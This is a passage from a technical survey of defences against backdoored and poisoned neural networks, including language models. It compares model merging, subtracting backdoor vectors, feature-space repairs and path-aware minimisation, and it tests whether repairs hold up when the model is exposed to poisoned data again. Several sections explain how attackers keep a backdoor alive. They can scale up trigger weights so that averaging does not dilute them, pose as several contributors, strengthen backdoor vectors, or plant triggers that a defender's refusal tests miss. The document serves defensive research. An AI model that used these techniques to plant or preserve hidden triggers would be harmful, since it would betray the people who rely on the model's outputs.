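Marchenko Breneur and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on 20,000 examples, of which 1,000 were unsafe. Ordinary LoRA raised the share of harmful requests that the model did not refuse from 2.7% to 60.6%, and CSULoRA lowered it to 1.7%. The average score on instruction-following, which the safe examples taught, rose from 73.6% to 83.0% with ordinary LoRA and was 79.2% after the correction. The researchers detected refusals by searching for typical phrases, which can count a harmful answer as a refusal if it opens with an apology. SafeLoRA, an earlier method that fully projects selected updates onto similar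 directions, left 62.1% of harmful requests unrefused on this model but only 4.0% on Gemma-3-4B-it.

Safe directions may not be separate from useful ones. *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct* (Ponkshe, 2026) reports experiments on five models from the Llama and Qwen families in which subspaces that amplified safe behaviour also amplified useful behaviour, and harmful and harmless prompts activated overlapping representations. These results suggest that a restriction tight enough to protect every refusal would also block some useful learning.

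Protecting refusals on known prompts can still allow a backdoor. In the adapter example with a trigger signal s, if s is 0 on every harmful prompt that the GuardSpace defender recorded, P leaves the direction of s open, and poisoned data can teach the adapter to comply when s is 1. The model would still refuse the recorded prompts, so the defender's own safety test would not reveal the backdoor. Polly's span excludes the s direction unless some trusted adapter uses it.

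## Merging fine-tuned models when some carry backdoors

Restricting the directions of fine-tuning protects a model that its owner trains. Many people instead download models that others have fine-tuned and merge them, which means combining their weights into one model with little or no further training. If one of these models has a backdoor, merging can weaken the backdoor or pass it on to the merged model. Which happens depends largely on whether the models all do the same task.

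### Task vectors and averaging

Averaging the weights of models fine-tuned from one pretrained model works because the straight line between them often has no loss barrier. *Plato's Form* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding by Wortsman and others that the average can be more accurate than the best of the models.

A task vector is the difference between a model's fine-tuned weights and the pretrained weights, τ = θ − θ₀. Merging adds the task vectors of n models to the pretrained weights:

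merged model = θ₀ + λ₁τ₁ + λ₂τ₂ + … + λₙτₙ.

If every λ is 1/n, the result is the plain average of the models. Adding a task vector usually gives a model the corresponding skill, and subtracting one weakens that skill.

Suppose someone averages six models, one of which has a backdoor. One weight carries the trigger signal to the output and another carries the evidence for the true label. Both weights are 0 in the pretrained model.

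| Weight | Backdoored model | Each clean model | Average of six |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same task: evidence for the true label | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Same task: trigger | 5 | 0 | 0.83 |
| Different tasks: evidence for the true label | 3 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Different tasks: trigger | 5 | 0 | 0.83 |

When all six merged models do the same task, they all contribute evidence for the true label, and the trigger no longer outweighs it. When each model does a different task, merging reduces both the backdoored model's skill and its backdoor to a sixth of their original strength, so the trigger still determines the output on that model's task. Raising that model's merging coefficient λ to recover the skill strengthens the backdoor by the same factor.

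A backdoor that passes through several layers can fade faster, because averaging shrinks its weight in each layer. If a trigger neuron has two weights of 2, averaging with five clean models reduces each weight to 1/3, which cuts the trigger's strength from 4 to about 0.11.

### Averaging models for the same task

Arora, He and colleagues (2024), in *Here's a Free Lunch*, proposed removing backdoors from language models by plain averaging of model weights. They fine-tuned BERT on SST-2, a film-review dataset, to make one clean model and five backdoored ones. For each backdoored model, they poisoned 20% of the training examples, using a different kind of trigger each time but the same target label. The table gives attack success rates.

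| Trigger | Backdoored model alone | Averaged with the clean model | All five backdoored models averaged | All six averaged | Clean model alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare words | 100% | 59.3% | 17.3% | 12.7% | 8.6% |
| Added sentence | 100% | 34.7% | 4.0% | 3.9% | 3.8% |
| Sentence structure | 95.7% | 38.5% | 20.6% | 19.2% | 16.8% |
| Learned synonyms | 97.9% | 66.1% | 37.2% | 32.0% | 21.5% |
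| Words typical of one label | 81.5% | 58.0% | 48.6% | 47.5% | 41.4% |

Merging with one clean model was not enough to remove a backdoor, but merging five backdoored models largely removed their backdoors, because each model was clean with respect to the other four triggers. Averaging all six models kept clean accuracy at about 93%. The last column is roughly the lowest attack success rate one can expect, since even a clean model gives the attacker's label to some altered sentences.

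On three other datasets, the six-model average reduced the mean attack success rate from 91.0% to 2.8% for news topics, from 98.9% to 26.5% for question answering, and from 96.8% to 50.5% for offensive language. The rates for clean models were 2.1%, 15.4% and 42.4%, respectively. A competing defence that filters out suspicious inputs did better on the last two datasets, but it requires knowing how many inputs are poisoned. Averaging also worked on Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B models fine-tuned with LoRA, reducing the rare-word trigger's success rate on SST-2 to 7.0% and 5.0%, respectively.

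The clean models need not be trained on the same dataset as the backdoored ones. Arora and colleagues averaged the backdoored SST-2 models with clean models trained on other reviews. When they added only a model trained on IMDB film reviews, the rare-word trigger still worked 99.5% of the time. Adding two more, trained on Yelp and Amazon reviews, reduced this to 13.1%, with clean accuracy at 91.1%.

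Longer training gives a backdoored model more influence on the averaged model, probably because its weights have moved farther from the pretrained ones. When Arora and colleagues averaged a model backdoored for nine epochs with a clean model trained for three, attack success was 67.3%, far higher than for their other pairings. They then tested 200 random six-model combinations with mixed training lengths, and most came close to the clean model. They conclude that the defence doesn't depend on training length, but their evidence supports this only for larger groups of models.

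### Averaging models for different tasks

Merging becomes riskier when each model does a different task. In *Mitigating the Backdoor Effect for Multi-Task Model Merging via Safety-Aware Subspace* (2024), Yang, Tang and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP separately on six image datasets: handwritten digits (MNIST), house numbers (SVHN), car models, textures, aerial scenes (RESISC45) and satellite images of land use (EuroSAT). They planted backdoors in the aerial-scene and satellite models using TrojViT, an attack designed for vision transformers, and merged all six models.

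Plain averaging left attack success at 93.1% across the two affected tasks, and clean accuracy over the six tasks fell to 71.5%. The most accurate existing merging method learned a separate λ for each layer and masked out weights where the tasks interfered. It raised clean accuracy to 85.9% but left attack success at 70.8%, compared with 33.2% for clean models on the same two tasks. Yang and colleagues call this survival "backdoor succession".

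They also describe "backdoor transfer", in which merging makes a clean task vulnerable. On the house-number task, attack success rose from 36.2% for the clean model to 73.2% after plain averaging. But they compare merged models with single clean models, not with a merge of six clean models, so part of the rise may come from merging itself. Their results for different choices of backdoored models make this likely.

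| Backdoored models in the plain average | Attack success on house numbers | Attack success on satellite images |
|---|---|---|
| No merge (clean model alone) | 36.2% | 24.4% |
| Textures | 72.0% | 83.6% |
| Aerial scenes and satellite images | 73.2% | 100% (backdoored task) |
| Handwritten digits and cars | 89.4% | 85.6% |

The satellite task was about equally vulnerable whether the backdoor came from the texture model or from the digit and car models. Merging also reduced clean accuracy on house numbers from 96.3% to about 67%, and a weakened classifier is probably easier to mislead. The further rise in attack success on house numbers, to 89.4%, looks more like real transfer of the backdoor, perhaps from the handwritten-digit model, whose task is similar.

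### Defence-Aware Merging

Yang and colleagues' method, Defence-Aware Merging, looks for the parts of the task vectors that are safe to keep and resets the rest to the pretrained weights. It assumes that the pretrained model is clean, and it needs some unlabelled images from each task but no knowledge of the trigger.

The design uses two masks, each with a number between 0 and 1 for every weight. The task-shared mask picks out weights where the tasks interfere, and the backdoor-detection mask picks out weights that react strongly to a simulated trigger. Training alternates between the following steps:

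1. Multiply every task vector by the masks and rescale it, then merge. Where a mask is 0, the merged model has the pretrained weight.
2. Adjust the merging coefficients λ to lower the loss on ordinary pictures.
3. For each task, search for one small change to its pictures that can stand in for the unknown trigger.
4. Adjust the masks to lower the loss on both ordinary pictures and pictures with the simulated trigger. A constant α sets how much the second loss counts.

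In the toy example, a mask value of 0 at the trigger weight returns that weight to 0, which removes the backdoor. The same mask applies to every task vector, so any skill that uses this weight is lost too, and the method must therefore trade accuracy for safety. In practice, Yang and colleagues set the two masks equal to make training easier, so the method trains one mask with two losses.

The choice of loss may limit the method. Yang and colleagues use entropy because the pictures have no labels, and entropy is low whenever the model is confident. With two possible labels, a 99% confident prediction has an entropy of 0.056 whether it is right or wrong. The published algorithm lowers entropy both when it searches for the simulated trigger and when it adjusts the mask. A backdoored model is already confident on triggered pictures, so lowering entropy does not directly push it towards the true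 label.

The table shows the main comparison, with two backdoored and four clean models.

| Method | Clean accuracy, six tasks | Attack success, two affected tasks | Attack success, six tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate clean models | 91.2% | 33.2% | 24.8% |
| Plain average | 71.5% | 93.1% | 53.8% |
| Fisher merging (weights each parameter by its estimated importance) | 76.3% | 59.6% | 38.9% |
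| Most accurate earlier method | 85.9% | 70.8% | 37.7% |
| Defence-Aware Merging | 85.2% | 64.5% | 35.8% |

Yang and colleagues report that Defence-Aware Merging lowers attack success by 2 to 10 percentage points and reduces accuracy by about 1 point. That is a good trade-off but a weak defence. On the satellite task, attack success fell from 95.7% to 85.6%, so the backdoor still worked on most triggered pictures. Fisher merging had lower attack success on the affected tasks but was much less accurate. On house numbers, where the merged model's backdoor problem was supposed to come from transfer, Defence-Aware Merging had slightly higher attack success than the most accurate earlier method (47.1% against 44.7%).

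The method did better when four of the six models were backdoored. Attack success on the affected tasks fell from 44.5% to 34.0%, and clean accuracy fell from 86.6% to 85.9%. When only the texture model was backdoored, attack success on textures was 31.3% with the earlier method and 24.3% with Defence-Aware Merging, close to the clean model's 22.8%.

Adding clean models for the affected tasks helped more than changing the merging method. When Yang and colleagues added one clean model for each of the two backdoored ones, plain averaging had 29.5% attack success and 83.8% clean accuracy. Defence-Aware Merging with the same eight models had 24.5% attack success and 85.8% clean accuracy. The toy example shows that a second model for the same task helps because it adds to the evidence for the true label without strengthening the trigger.

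### A backdoor as a vector

Pawlak, Dubiński and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Vectors*, isolate a backdoor by subtracting the weights of a clean fine-tuned model from those of a backdoored model trained on the same task. Adding this backdoor vector to a clean model plants the backdoor, and subtracting it from a backdoored model weakens the attack.

They used these vectors to test the claim that averaging removes backdoors. They merged one backdoored CLIP model with nine clean models fine-tuned for the same task, which should favour the defender. The backdoored model's trigger was either a fixed patch or a patch optimised to mislead the pretrained model, as in the BadMerging attack. Each trigger covered 1% of the image.

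| Attack | Attack success after merging, CIFAR-100 | Attack success after merging, ImageNet-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed patch | 0.2% | 0.3% |
| Fixed patch, strengthened | 12.2% | 29.5% |
| Optimised patch | 27.3% | 84.0% |
| Optimised patch, strengthened | 97.2% | 99.99% |

Averaging removed the ordinary patch backdoor almost completely but often failed against the optimised patch, which exploits a weakness that every merged model inherits from the pretrained model. Averaging dilutes what one contributor added during fine-tuning but leaves the shared pretrained weights unchanged. Pawlak and colleagues found that such triggers still worked when all the merged models were clean.

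An attacker can strengthen a backdoor by subtracting each of several clean models from the backdoored one, which gives several versions of the backdoor vector. The attacker then adds these versions and keeps only the weights whose change has the same sign in all of them. This makes the remaining changes larger, but size alone doesn't explain the stronger attack. When Pawlak and colleagues kept the same number of weights at random, the optimised patch reached only 35.9% on CIFAR-100. Results for the strengthened fixed patch also varied widely between runs.

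In the toy example, an attacker could defeat averaging simply by scaling up the trigger weight. If the attacker sets it to 30 instead of 5, averaging with five clean models still leaves a weight of 5, and the larger weight does not raise the clean loss.

The defence in the same paper uses the similarity between attacks. Backdoor vectors from optimised patches pointed in similar directions, with cosines of 0.60 to 0.72. The defender therefore plants a backdoor with a white-square trigger, computes its vector and subtracts it from the merged model. Against the optimised patch, this lowered attack success from 84.0% to 66.8% on ImageNet-100 and from 27.3% to 20.7% on CIFAR-100, while reducing accuracy by less than half a point. Against the strengthened version on ImageNet-100, it had almost no effect, leaving attack success at 99.8%. The method needs no information about the attack, but it offers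 little protection at these success rates.

### Moving the repair from weights to features

Subtracting weights can cause much more damage when the merged models do different tasks. Zhu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *From Parameters to Feature Space*, tested the white-square subtraction on a merge of six CLIP models for different tasks. Average clean accuracy fell from 63.6% to 42.9%, and the attack still succeeded 64.2% of the time. They attribute the loss to how hard it is to separate the weights that carry the backdoor from those that ordinary tasks need. In Pawlak and colleagues' main test, nine clean models for the same task could make up for what the subtraction removed.

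Zhu and colleagues instead work with features, the numbers that a network computes from a picture before the final classification. Their method relies on cross-task linearity. If two models come from the same pretrained model, a mixture of their weights produces roughly the same mixture of their features:

f((1 − α)·θ₁ + α·θ₂) ≈ (1 − α)·f(θ₁) + α·f(θ₂).

Averaging the weights of two models in proportions α and 1 − α approximates averaging their outputs f in the same proportions. The error is at most α(1 − α)·H·d²/2, where d is the distance between the two models and H bounds the curvature of f between them. For example, if f(w) = w², w₁ = 1 and w₂ = 3, the midpoint gives 4 and the average of the two outputs is 5, so the error is 1. The formula also gives 0.5 × 0.5 × 2 × 4 / 2 = 1. The approximation is most accurate when the models are close together, f curves little between them, and α is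 near 0 or 1.

The defence, called Linear Feature Path Minimization (LFPM), trains one extra model and mixes it into the merged model. It uses 10,000 ImageNet images, which need not come from any of the merged tasks.

1. Split the feature space into a part that determines the correct label and a part at right angles to it, where a backdoor could act without disturbing ordinary predictions.
2. Learn a pattern to add to the pictures that strongly changes the second part of their features in the merged model and hardly changes the first. This pattern takes the place of the unknown trigger.
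3. Fine-tune the pretrained model to classify the altered pictures correctly. The loss covers mixtures of its features with the merged model's features, and small worst-case changes to the pattern.
4. Subtract the pretrained weights to obtain a task vector, and mix it with the merged task vector in proportions α and 1 − α.

Cross-task linearity lets training mix features instead of building a new network for every α. Step 4 still mixes the weights, so the finished defence is a single network.

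In the main test, the attacker supplied a backdoored model for CIFAR-100 and aimed the trigger at the car task. The clean car model already gave the attacker's label to 79.3% of triggered pictures, which suggests that an optimised trigger depends little on the backdoored model.

| Defence | Attack success on cars, full fine-tuning | Average clean accuracy, full fine-tuning | Attack success on cars, LoRA | Average clean accuracy, LoRA |
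|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.4% | 63.6% | 86.1% | 58.4% |
| White-square subtraction | 64.2% | 42.9% | 8.6% | 38.8% |
| Sharpness-aware minimisation | 10.0% | 40.6% | 3.2% | 53.7% |
| LFPM | 0.5% | 58.7% | 3.8% | 54.5% |

With full fine-tuning, LFPM nearly eliminated the attack but lowered accuracy by about five points. With LoRA, it was less than one point more accurate than sharpness-aware minimisation. Before any repair, the merged model was also a poor classifier compared with the six separate models, which averaged 83.2% accuracy.

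Zhu and colleagues then tested an attacker who knew the method. The attacker trained the backdoor's features to resemble clean ones and the trigger to keep working on mixtures of clean and backdoored features. The attack succeeded on 99.96% of pictures without a defence. LFPM reduced this to 2.4%, with a clean accuracy of 57.1%.

### Dilution and subtraction in language models

*Lethe* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2025) dilutes the backdoor in a language model by merging the model with a clean one that the defender trains. The method suits a customer who pays an outside company to fine-tune a model and doesn't trust the result. The customer fine-tunes a copy of the original model with LoRA on about 10% of the clean data and merges it with the delivered model. Lethe also adds dictionary definitions of keywords to each prompt, to draw the model's attention away from the trigger.

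The attack that was hardest to remove with ordinary fine-tuning required several trigger words to appear together. On Llama-2-7B and the SST-2 reviews, this backdoor still worked every time after fine-tuning on clean data. Nearly all of the reduction came from merging, which alone lowered the attack's success rate to 8.9%. Definitions alone lowered it to 94.8%, and the two together to 6.6%. Clean accuracy rose from 91.4% to 93.9% after the full repair.

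An attacker who expects the merge can train a clean model and subtract it from the backdoored one before delivery. On five language models and a dataset of labelled emotions, this attack succeeded 71–100% of the time without a defence and 9–15% with the Lethe defence. A defender who can train a good clean model could use it directly, so merging is worthwhile only if the merged model is more accurate than the clean one.

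*Plato's Form* describes ProtoPurify, a method that subtracts instead. The defender simulates many attacks on the base model, computes a backdoor vector for each, and combines the vectors into prototypes, for example by averaging. ProtoPurify picks the prototype most similar to the suspect model's update and finds the layer above which the similarity rises sharply. From that layer up, it splits each weight update into independent components and shrinks only those that match the prototype unusually well.

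Chen and colleagues report attack success below 10% and a loss of clean accuracy under 3% with ProtoPurify on Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B. The method leaves the lower layers and unmatched components unchanged, which may avoid some of the damage from subtracting a whole vector. The defender can reuse the prototypes on other models with the same base, but an attack unlike any in the pool may not match them.

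### When averaging removes a backdoor

Averaging removes a backdoor when most of the models perform the affected task, lack that trigger and have task vectors of similar size. The trigger must also depend on changes one contributor made during fine-tuning. If it exploits the shared pretrained model, merging in more models fine-tuned from that base does not dilute it.

The number of merged models is therefore a poor measure of safety. Merging Arora and colleagues' five backdoored models removed the backdoors because their triggers differed. As with the compressed subspace, one attacker can pose as several contributors. If three of six models had the same trigger weight of 5, the average would be 2.5, compared with 0.83 if only one did. A defender who trains at least one of the models and limits the size of every task vector would be better protected against this attacker, but still not against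 a weakness in the pretrained model.

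## Whether a repaired model stays repaired

Researchers usually measure attack success right after a repair. Many owners fine-tune the repaired model for their own task, and some of the new data may come from the same sources as the original training data. In *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense*, Min, Qin and colleagues (2024) tested how much of a backdoor returns during this fine-tuning. After five leading repairs, most of it returned within a few epochs. They used straight lines in parameter space to explain why, and based a new repair on that explanation.

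### Re-exposing a repaired model

Min and colleagues fine-tuned each repaired CIFAR-10 classifier for five epochs on 1,000 pictures. A handful carried the attacker's trigger and label, and the rest were ordinary pictures, which kept clean accuracy up. The original attack had poisoned 2,500 pictures, or 5% of the training set.

A network that never had a backdoor can also learn one from data like this, so the test needs a comparison. Min and colleagues used so few poisoned pictures that a network previously trained only on clean data hardly learned the trigger from them. For reference, they also repaired the backdoored network by fine-tuning it on pictures that carried the real trigger and their true labels. An owner who doesn't know the trigger can't do this, but it shows how well a repair could hold.

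The table gives averages over four attacks (corner patch, blended, sample-specific and label-consistent) on a ResNet-18 with 5% poisoning.

| Network | Attack success after repair | Attack success after re-exposure | Clean accuracy after repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean network, no repair | 0.7% | 2.7% | 95.1% |
| Correction with the true trigger | 1.3% | 2.2% | 93.5% |
| Adversarial neuron pruning | 1.5% | 83.9% | 93.7% |
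| I-BAU | 2.9% | 98.3% | 93.1% |
| Sharpness-aware fine-tuning | 3.0% | 87.3% | 93.1% |
| Feature-shift tuning (fine-tuning that also shifts the network's internal features) | 0.7% | 93.9% | 94.0% |
| BTI-DBF (reconstructs the trigger, then trains on it with true labels) | 1.5% | 92.1% | 92.6% |

Feature-shift tuning had the lowest attack success of the five repairs at first but the second highest after re-exposure, so a low rate right after a repair is a poor guide to the later rate. After re-exposure, the corner patch again worked on every triggered picture for all five repairs. Averaged over all of Min and colleagues' settings, re-exposure raised attack success by about 82 points after pruning and about 85 after feature-shift tuning.

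On a ResNet-50, attack success returned to only 18% for the corner patch after I-BAU, and for the label-consistent attack after sharpness-aware fine-tuning. But at 5% poisoning, for each repair and each of the three network designs, at least one backdoor returned to 75% or more. Min and colleagues also found that an attacker who can only query a repaired model, without changing its weights, can often reactivate the backdoor, raising attack success by 66 points on average.

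### The line from the backdoored model to the repaired one

To see where the repairs had ended up, Min and colleagues tested networks along the straight line from the backdoored weights, w_b (t = 0), to the repaired weights, w_r (t = 1). At each t they measured how often the network gave the attacker's label to triggered pictures, and how often it misclassified ordinary ones. The error on ordinary pictures hardly rose anywhere on the line, so the line is a low-loss subspace for the ordinary task, and only the strength of the backdoor changes along it.

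After an ordinary repair, attack success exceeds 20% once t, the repaired network's share of the mixture with the backdoored network, falls below 0.5. With the true-trigger correction, attack success is at most 2% at t = 0.5 and stays low until t falls below about 0.2.

The toy network with a trigger weight c illustrates the difference. Suppose the backdoored network has c = 5 and the evidence for the true label has strength 3, so the attack works whenever c is above 3. An ordinary repair stops at c = 2 and a full correction continues to c = −5, so both repaired networks resist the trigger.

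| Share of the repaired network, t | 1 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger weight, ordinary repair | 2 | 2.6 | 3.2 | 3.8 | 4.4 | 5 |
| Trigger weight, full correction | −5 | −3 | −1 | 1 | 3 | 5 |

The ordinary repair loses its protection a third of the way back to the poisoned network, and the full correction loses it four fifths of the way back. Renewed poisoning has to raise c by 1 after the ordinary repair and by 8 after the full correction. In a clean network, which starts at c = 0, poisoning has to raise it by 3.

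Min and colleagues reach the same conclusion for real networks. Ordinary repairs stop as soon as attack success is low, when the weights are still close to the backdoored ones along this line, and a little further training can bring the backdoor back. They also found that attack success stayed low along the straight line from each ordinary repair to the true-trigger correction. On triggered images, the repaired networks therefore share one basin, and the ordinary repairs seem to lie nearer its edge.

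The mixing ratio t is a fraction of each line's length, though, and the lines can differ in length, so two repairs at the same t may be at different distances from the backdoored weights. The plots also show only a correlation between how late the backdoor returns along the line and how well the model resists re-exposure. Pushing a repair farther along the line and checking whether the backdoor still returned would give stronger evidence.

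### Path-aware minimisation

Min and colleagues' remedy, path-aware minimisation, makes that push. Ordinary training on triggered pictures with true labels slows down once the network labels them correctly, because the gradient becomes small. The gradient is larger at weights nearer the backdoored network, where the trigger still has some effect, so the method takes its gradient there. The procedure is as follows:

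1. Reconstruct a likely trigger with BTI-DBF, and add it to some of the clean pictures without changing their labels. Mix these with ordinary clean pictures.
2. Start from the backdoored weights w_b, and call the current weights w.
3. Compute the direction from the current weights back to the backdoored ones, d = w_b − w.
4. Move a fixed distance ρ in that direction, to the point w + ρ·d/‖d‖, where ‖d‖ is the length of d.
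5. Compute the loss gradient at this point on a small batch of the mixed pictures.
6. Apply the gradient to w itself, not to the point where it was computed, and repeat from step 3.

At the start, w equals w_b and d is zero, so the division in step 4 is undefined. An implementation needs to make an ordinary update first or add a tiny constant to the denominator.

In the toy network, let the loss on a triggered picture be ln(1 + e^(c − 3)), the cross-entropy when the attacker's label has strength c and the true label has strength 3. At c = 1 the slope is 0.12, so ordinary training is already slowing down. With ρ = 2, path-aware minimisation instead uses the slope at c = 3, which is 0.5, and slows down to the same degree only when c reaches −1. The trigger weight here ends up lower by exactly ρ, which acts as a safety margin.

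Sharpness-aware fine-tuning also takes its gradient at a shifted point, but it shifts towards the nearby weights with the highest loss on the current images, whatever direction that is. To test whether the direction matters, Min and colleagues combined sharpness-aware fine-tuning with the same reconstructed triggers. After re-exposure, attack success averaged 96.5% for the combination and 4.6% for path-aware minimisation.

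The next table gives averages over the attacks for 5% poisoning. The last column is the reference repair with the true trigger.

| Network and data | Clean accuracy before repair | Clean accuracy after | Attack success after repair | After re-exposure | True-trigger correction after re-exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 94.6% | 92.7% | 2.2% | 4.6% | 2.2% |
| ResNet-50, CIFAR-10 | 94.1% | 92.4% | 1.2% | 5.0% | 3.2% |
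| DenseNet-161, CIFAR-10 | 89.6% | 87.8% | 1.4% | 4.5% | 2.2% |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | 78.8% | 75.6% | 0.2% | 0.9% | 0.5% |
| ResNet-18, Tiny-ImageNet (200 classes) | 73.1% | 68.2% | 1.6% | 7.5% | 0.9% |

The backdoor hardly returned on CIFAR-10, and clean accuracy fell by about two points. On Tiny-ImageNet, clean accuracy fell by nearly five points, and the success rate of the sample-specific attack rose back to 14.3%.

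The step size ρ sets the balance between safety and accuracy. Min and colleagues varied it for the blended attack on a ResNet-18.

| ρ | Clean accuracy after repair | Attack success after repair | After re-exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 94.0% | 6.3% | 33.3% |
| 0.3 | 93.6% | 2.1% | 10.1% |
| 0.5 | 93.3% | 1.7% | 2.7% |
| 0.7 | 92.1% | 0.5% | 2.6% |
| 0.9 | 92.0% | 1.0% | 0.3% |

A larger step also made the backdoor return later along the line to the backdoored network. This is stronger evidence for the explanation than the first plots, because here the researchers changed the distance and the resistance changed with it.

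An owner would have to choose ρ without knowing the attack success rate. Min and colleagues suggest basing the choice on the largest loss of clean accuracy the owner will accept, for example by keeping accuracy above 92%. In their main CIFAR-10 tests, however, they set ρ to 0.5 for the blended and sample-specific attacks and 0.9 for the other two. An owner who doesn't know the attack could not set ρ this way.

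### A less favourable test in 2026

In *Rethinking Backdoor Adversarial Unlearning through the Lens of Catastrophic Forgetting*, Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2026) re-exposed repaired networks to ten attacks, including several whose triggers resemble features of ordinary pictures. The table gives averages for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. Without repair, the networks had 90.3% clean accuracy and 97.0% attack success.

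| Repair | Clean accuracy | Attack success after repair | After re-exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correction with the true trigger | 87.4% | 0.4% | 10.0% |
| SAU | 84.4% | 10.8% | 77.7% |
| BTI-DBF | 85.9% | 25.5% | 68.3% |
| Adversarial neuron pruning | 86.3% | 17.1% | 51.4% |
| Path-aware minimisation | 83.1% | 12.9% | 45.2% |
| BI-BAU (the paper's own method) | 84.2% | 3.9% | 12.5% |

Path-aware minimisation still held up better than the older repairs, but clean accuracy fell by seven percentage points and almost half of the attack success returned. The corner-patch attack's success rate rose back to 58%, whereas Min and colleagues had measured 1.5% at the same 10% poisoning rate.

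One difference is the data used for re-exposure. Zhu and colleagues report adding ordinary pictures equal to 0.02% of the training set, or ten pictures, while Min and colleagues used nearly 1,000. If the 0.02% is not a misprint, poisoned pictures made up a far larger share of each batch in Zhu and colleagues' test. Even so, the patch did not return at all after the true-trigger correction, so path-aware minimisation had left part of the backdoor in place that a better repair removed.

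Zhu and colleagues attribute these failures to the reconstructed triggers. BTI-DBF separates backdoor features from ordinary ones, and it does badly when the two are mixed. After repair with BTI-DBF, the sinusoidal attack still worked on 83% of pictures. Path-aware minimisation uses the same reconstructions, and in this test the success rate returned to 70% for the sinusoidal attack and 83% for the reflection attack.

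Even after correction with the true trigger, the reflection attack returned to a 71% success rate and the sample-specific attack to 26%, though the other eight attacks stayed below 3%.

Zhu and colleagues also work out what complete removal would require in a simplified network whose output changes in proportion to its weights. Let w_c be the weights before the network learned the backdoor. The output on every picture returns to its original value if

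w_r − w_b = −(w_b − w_c),

that is, if the repair exactly reverses the change that the poisoning made. They present this as a necessary condition, but their derivation shows only that it is sufficient, since a leftover difference in weights that neither clean nor triggered pictures respond to would do no harm. An owner doesn't have w_c, so the formula describes a goal and not a procedure.

The BI-BAU method searches for altered but still recognisable versions of clean pictures that the backdoored network gives the attacker's label, and trains the network to label them correctly. One penalty keeps the weights that matter for ordinary pictures near their old values. A second penalty has the form 1/(1 + D), where D measures how far the weights that matter for the altered pictures have moved from their values in the backdoored network. This penalty shrinks as D grows, so it rewards distance from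 the backdoored weights, much as path-aware minimisation does.

Across four attacks, attack success after re-exposure was 66% for training on changed pictures without any of these additions and 5.5% for the full method. It rose to 75% when the additions that target the backdoor were removed from the full method. Those additions include both the distance penalty and a rule for making the changed pictures, so the experiment doesn't show how much distance alone contributes.

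*Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions* (2026) reports re-exposure tests on LLaVA-1.5-7B, a model that answers questions about pictures, with 10 to 500 poisoned examples. Networks repaired by pruning regained high attack success after as few as 50 examples. Attack success rose much more slowly in networks repaired by OrthoPurify, which projects the directions used by the backdoor out of the weights.

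### Other triggers for the same backdoor

Re-exposure measures how easily the original trigger starts working again. A repaired network can also fail by reacting to patterns the attacker never used in training. Abad, Franch and colleagues (2026) call these alternative triggers in *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor*.

Researchers estimated the direction of a backdoor by subtracting a network's average internal features on pictures without the original trigger from its average on pictures with it. On a ResNet-18 with a patch backdoor, they shifted the features of 100 ordinary pictures along this direction. The probability of the attacker's label rose from 7% with no shift to about 90% when the shift was 60% of the trigger's full effect. Any change to a picture that moves its features the same way should therefore work as a trigger, and they searched for such changes one picture at a time.

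On CIFAR-10, a repair called BAN, which fine-tunes the network while disturbing its neurons, cut the original trigger's success rate to 8–21%, but alternative triggers still worked on 74–87% of pictures. After neural attention distillation, a repair that Li and colleagues proposed in 2021, the original trigger worked on 7–10% of pictures and alternative triggers on 63–85%.

Abad and colleagues then gave the defender the original trigger and fine-tuned the network on triggered images with their true labels, much as Min and colleagues did for their reference repair. The original trigger mostly stopped working, but alternative triggers often remained highly effective. So a network can resist re-exposure to the known trigger and still react to others. Training on the alternative triggers instead did not help, and attack success on CIFAR-10 stayed above 95% for the patch, blended and warping backdoors.

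It is less clear how much of this comes from the backdoor. The search could change each pixel by up to an eighth of its brightness range, and changes of that size can often mislead a network with no backdoor. A search for the attacker's label that ignored the backdoor direction also succeeded on over 99% of pictures for three of the four backdoors on CIFAR-10. The main results don't include the same test on a clean network, which Min and colleagues used as a control. The alternative triggers also differ from picture to picture, so an attacker cannot put one on a sticker and use it everywhere. Abad and colleagues leave the search for a universal trigger to future work.

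### What researchers usually test

Common practice falls far short of such tests. In a 2025 review of 183 papers, Abad and colleagues found that most tried one to five attacks on about three datasets. They date the newest of the five most popular attacks to 2021. About 65% of the papers at AI conferences reported attack success, but only 48% reported clean accuracy. At security conferences, the shares were about 80% and 39%. Only nine papers measured how well the attack was hidden.

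Abad and colleagues found that about 58% of the papers they reviewed tested the defence against an attacker who knew about it, though they also describe such tests as rare. They add that such a test does not by itself prove a defence effective. They sort the measures into three groups: performance on clean and triggered inputs, success at detecting attacks, and running time. None of the groups covers attack success after further training.

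Among the defences that use low-loss subspaces, path-aware minimisation has been tested under re-exposure twice, with the mixed results above. Neither Min and colleagues nor Zhu and colleagues included curve repair, neuron reordering, the compressed subspace, the span of trusted adapters or model merging in their comparisons. Peng and colleagues tested neuron reordering against an attacker who prepares for it, but their main experiments measure attack success only at the end of the repair. The nearest equivalent test for adapters is in *Suppression Is Not Erasure*, where a weakened backdoor returned after one or two epochs of retraining.

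Whether the repair lasts is a particular concern for curve repair. At t = 0.1, the setting Zhao and colleagues used for the VGG, the Bezier formula averages the suspect network, the control point and the other endpoint in proportions of 81%, 18% and 1%, so the repaired network stays close to the backdoored weights unless the control point is far away. Neuron reordering runs for three rounds, each starting from the previous round's result, so it can move the network farther than a single curve does, though each return curve restores part of the trigger's strength.

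Merging also leaves some of the trigger weight. In the toy example, averaging six models gives a trigger weight of 0.83, which is too low for the attack to work. Renewed poisoning would still need to add less weight than it would to a clean model, whose trigger weight is 0.

Training inside the span of trusted adapters may do better, because a model that never learned the trigger should behave like the clean network in Min and colleagues' test. But this works only if the span keeps the backdoor out, and it failed to do so in one of Polly's two tests with an attacker who searched inside the span.
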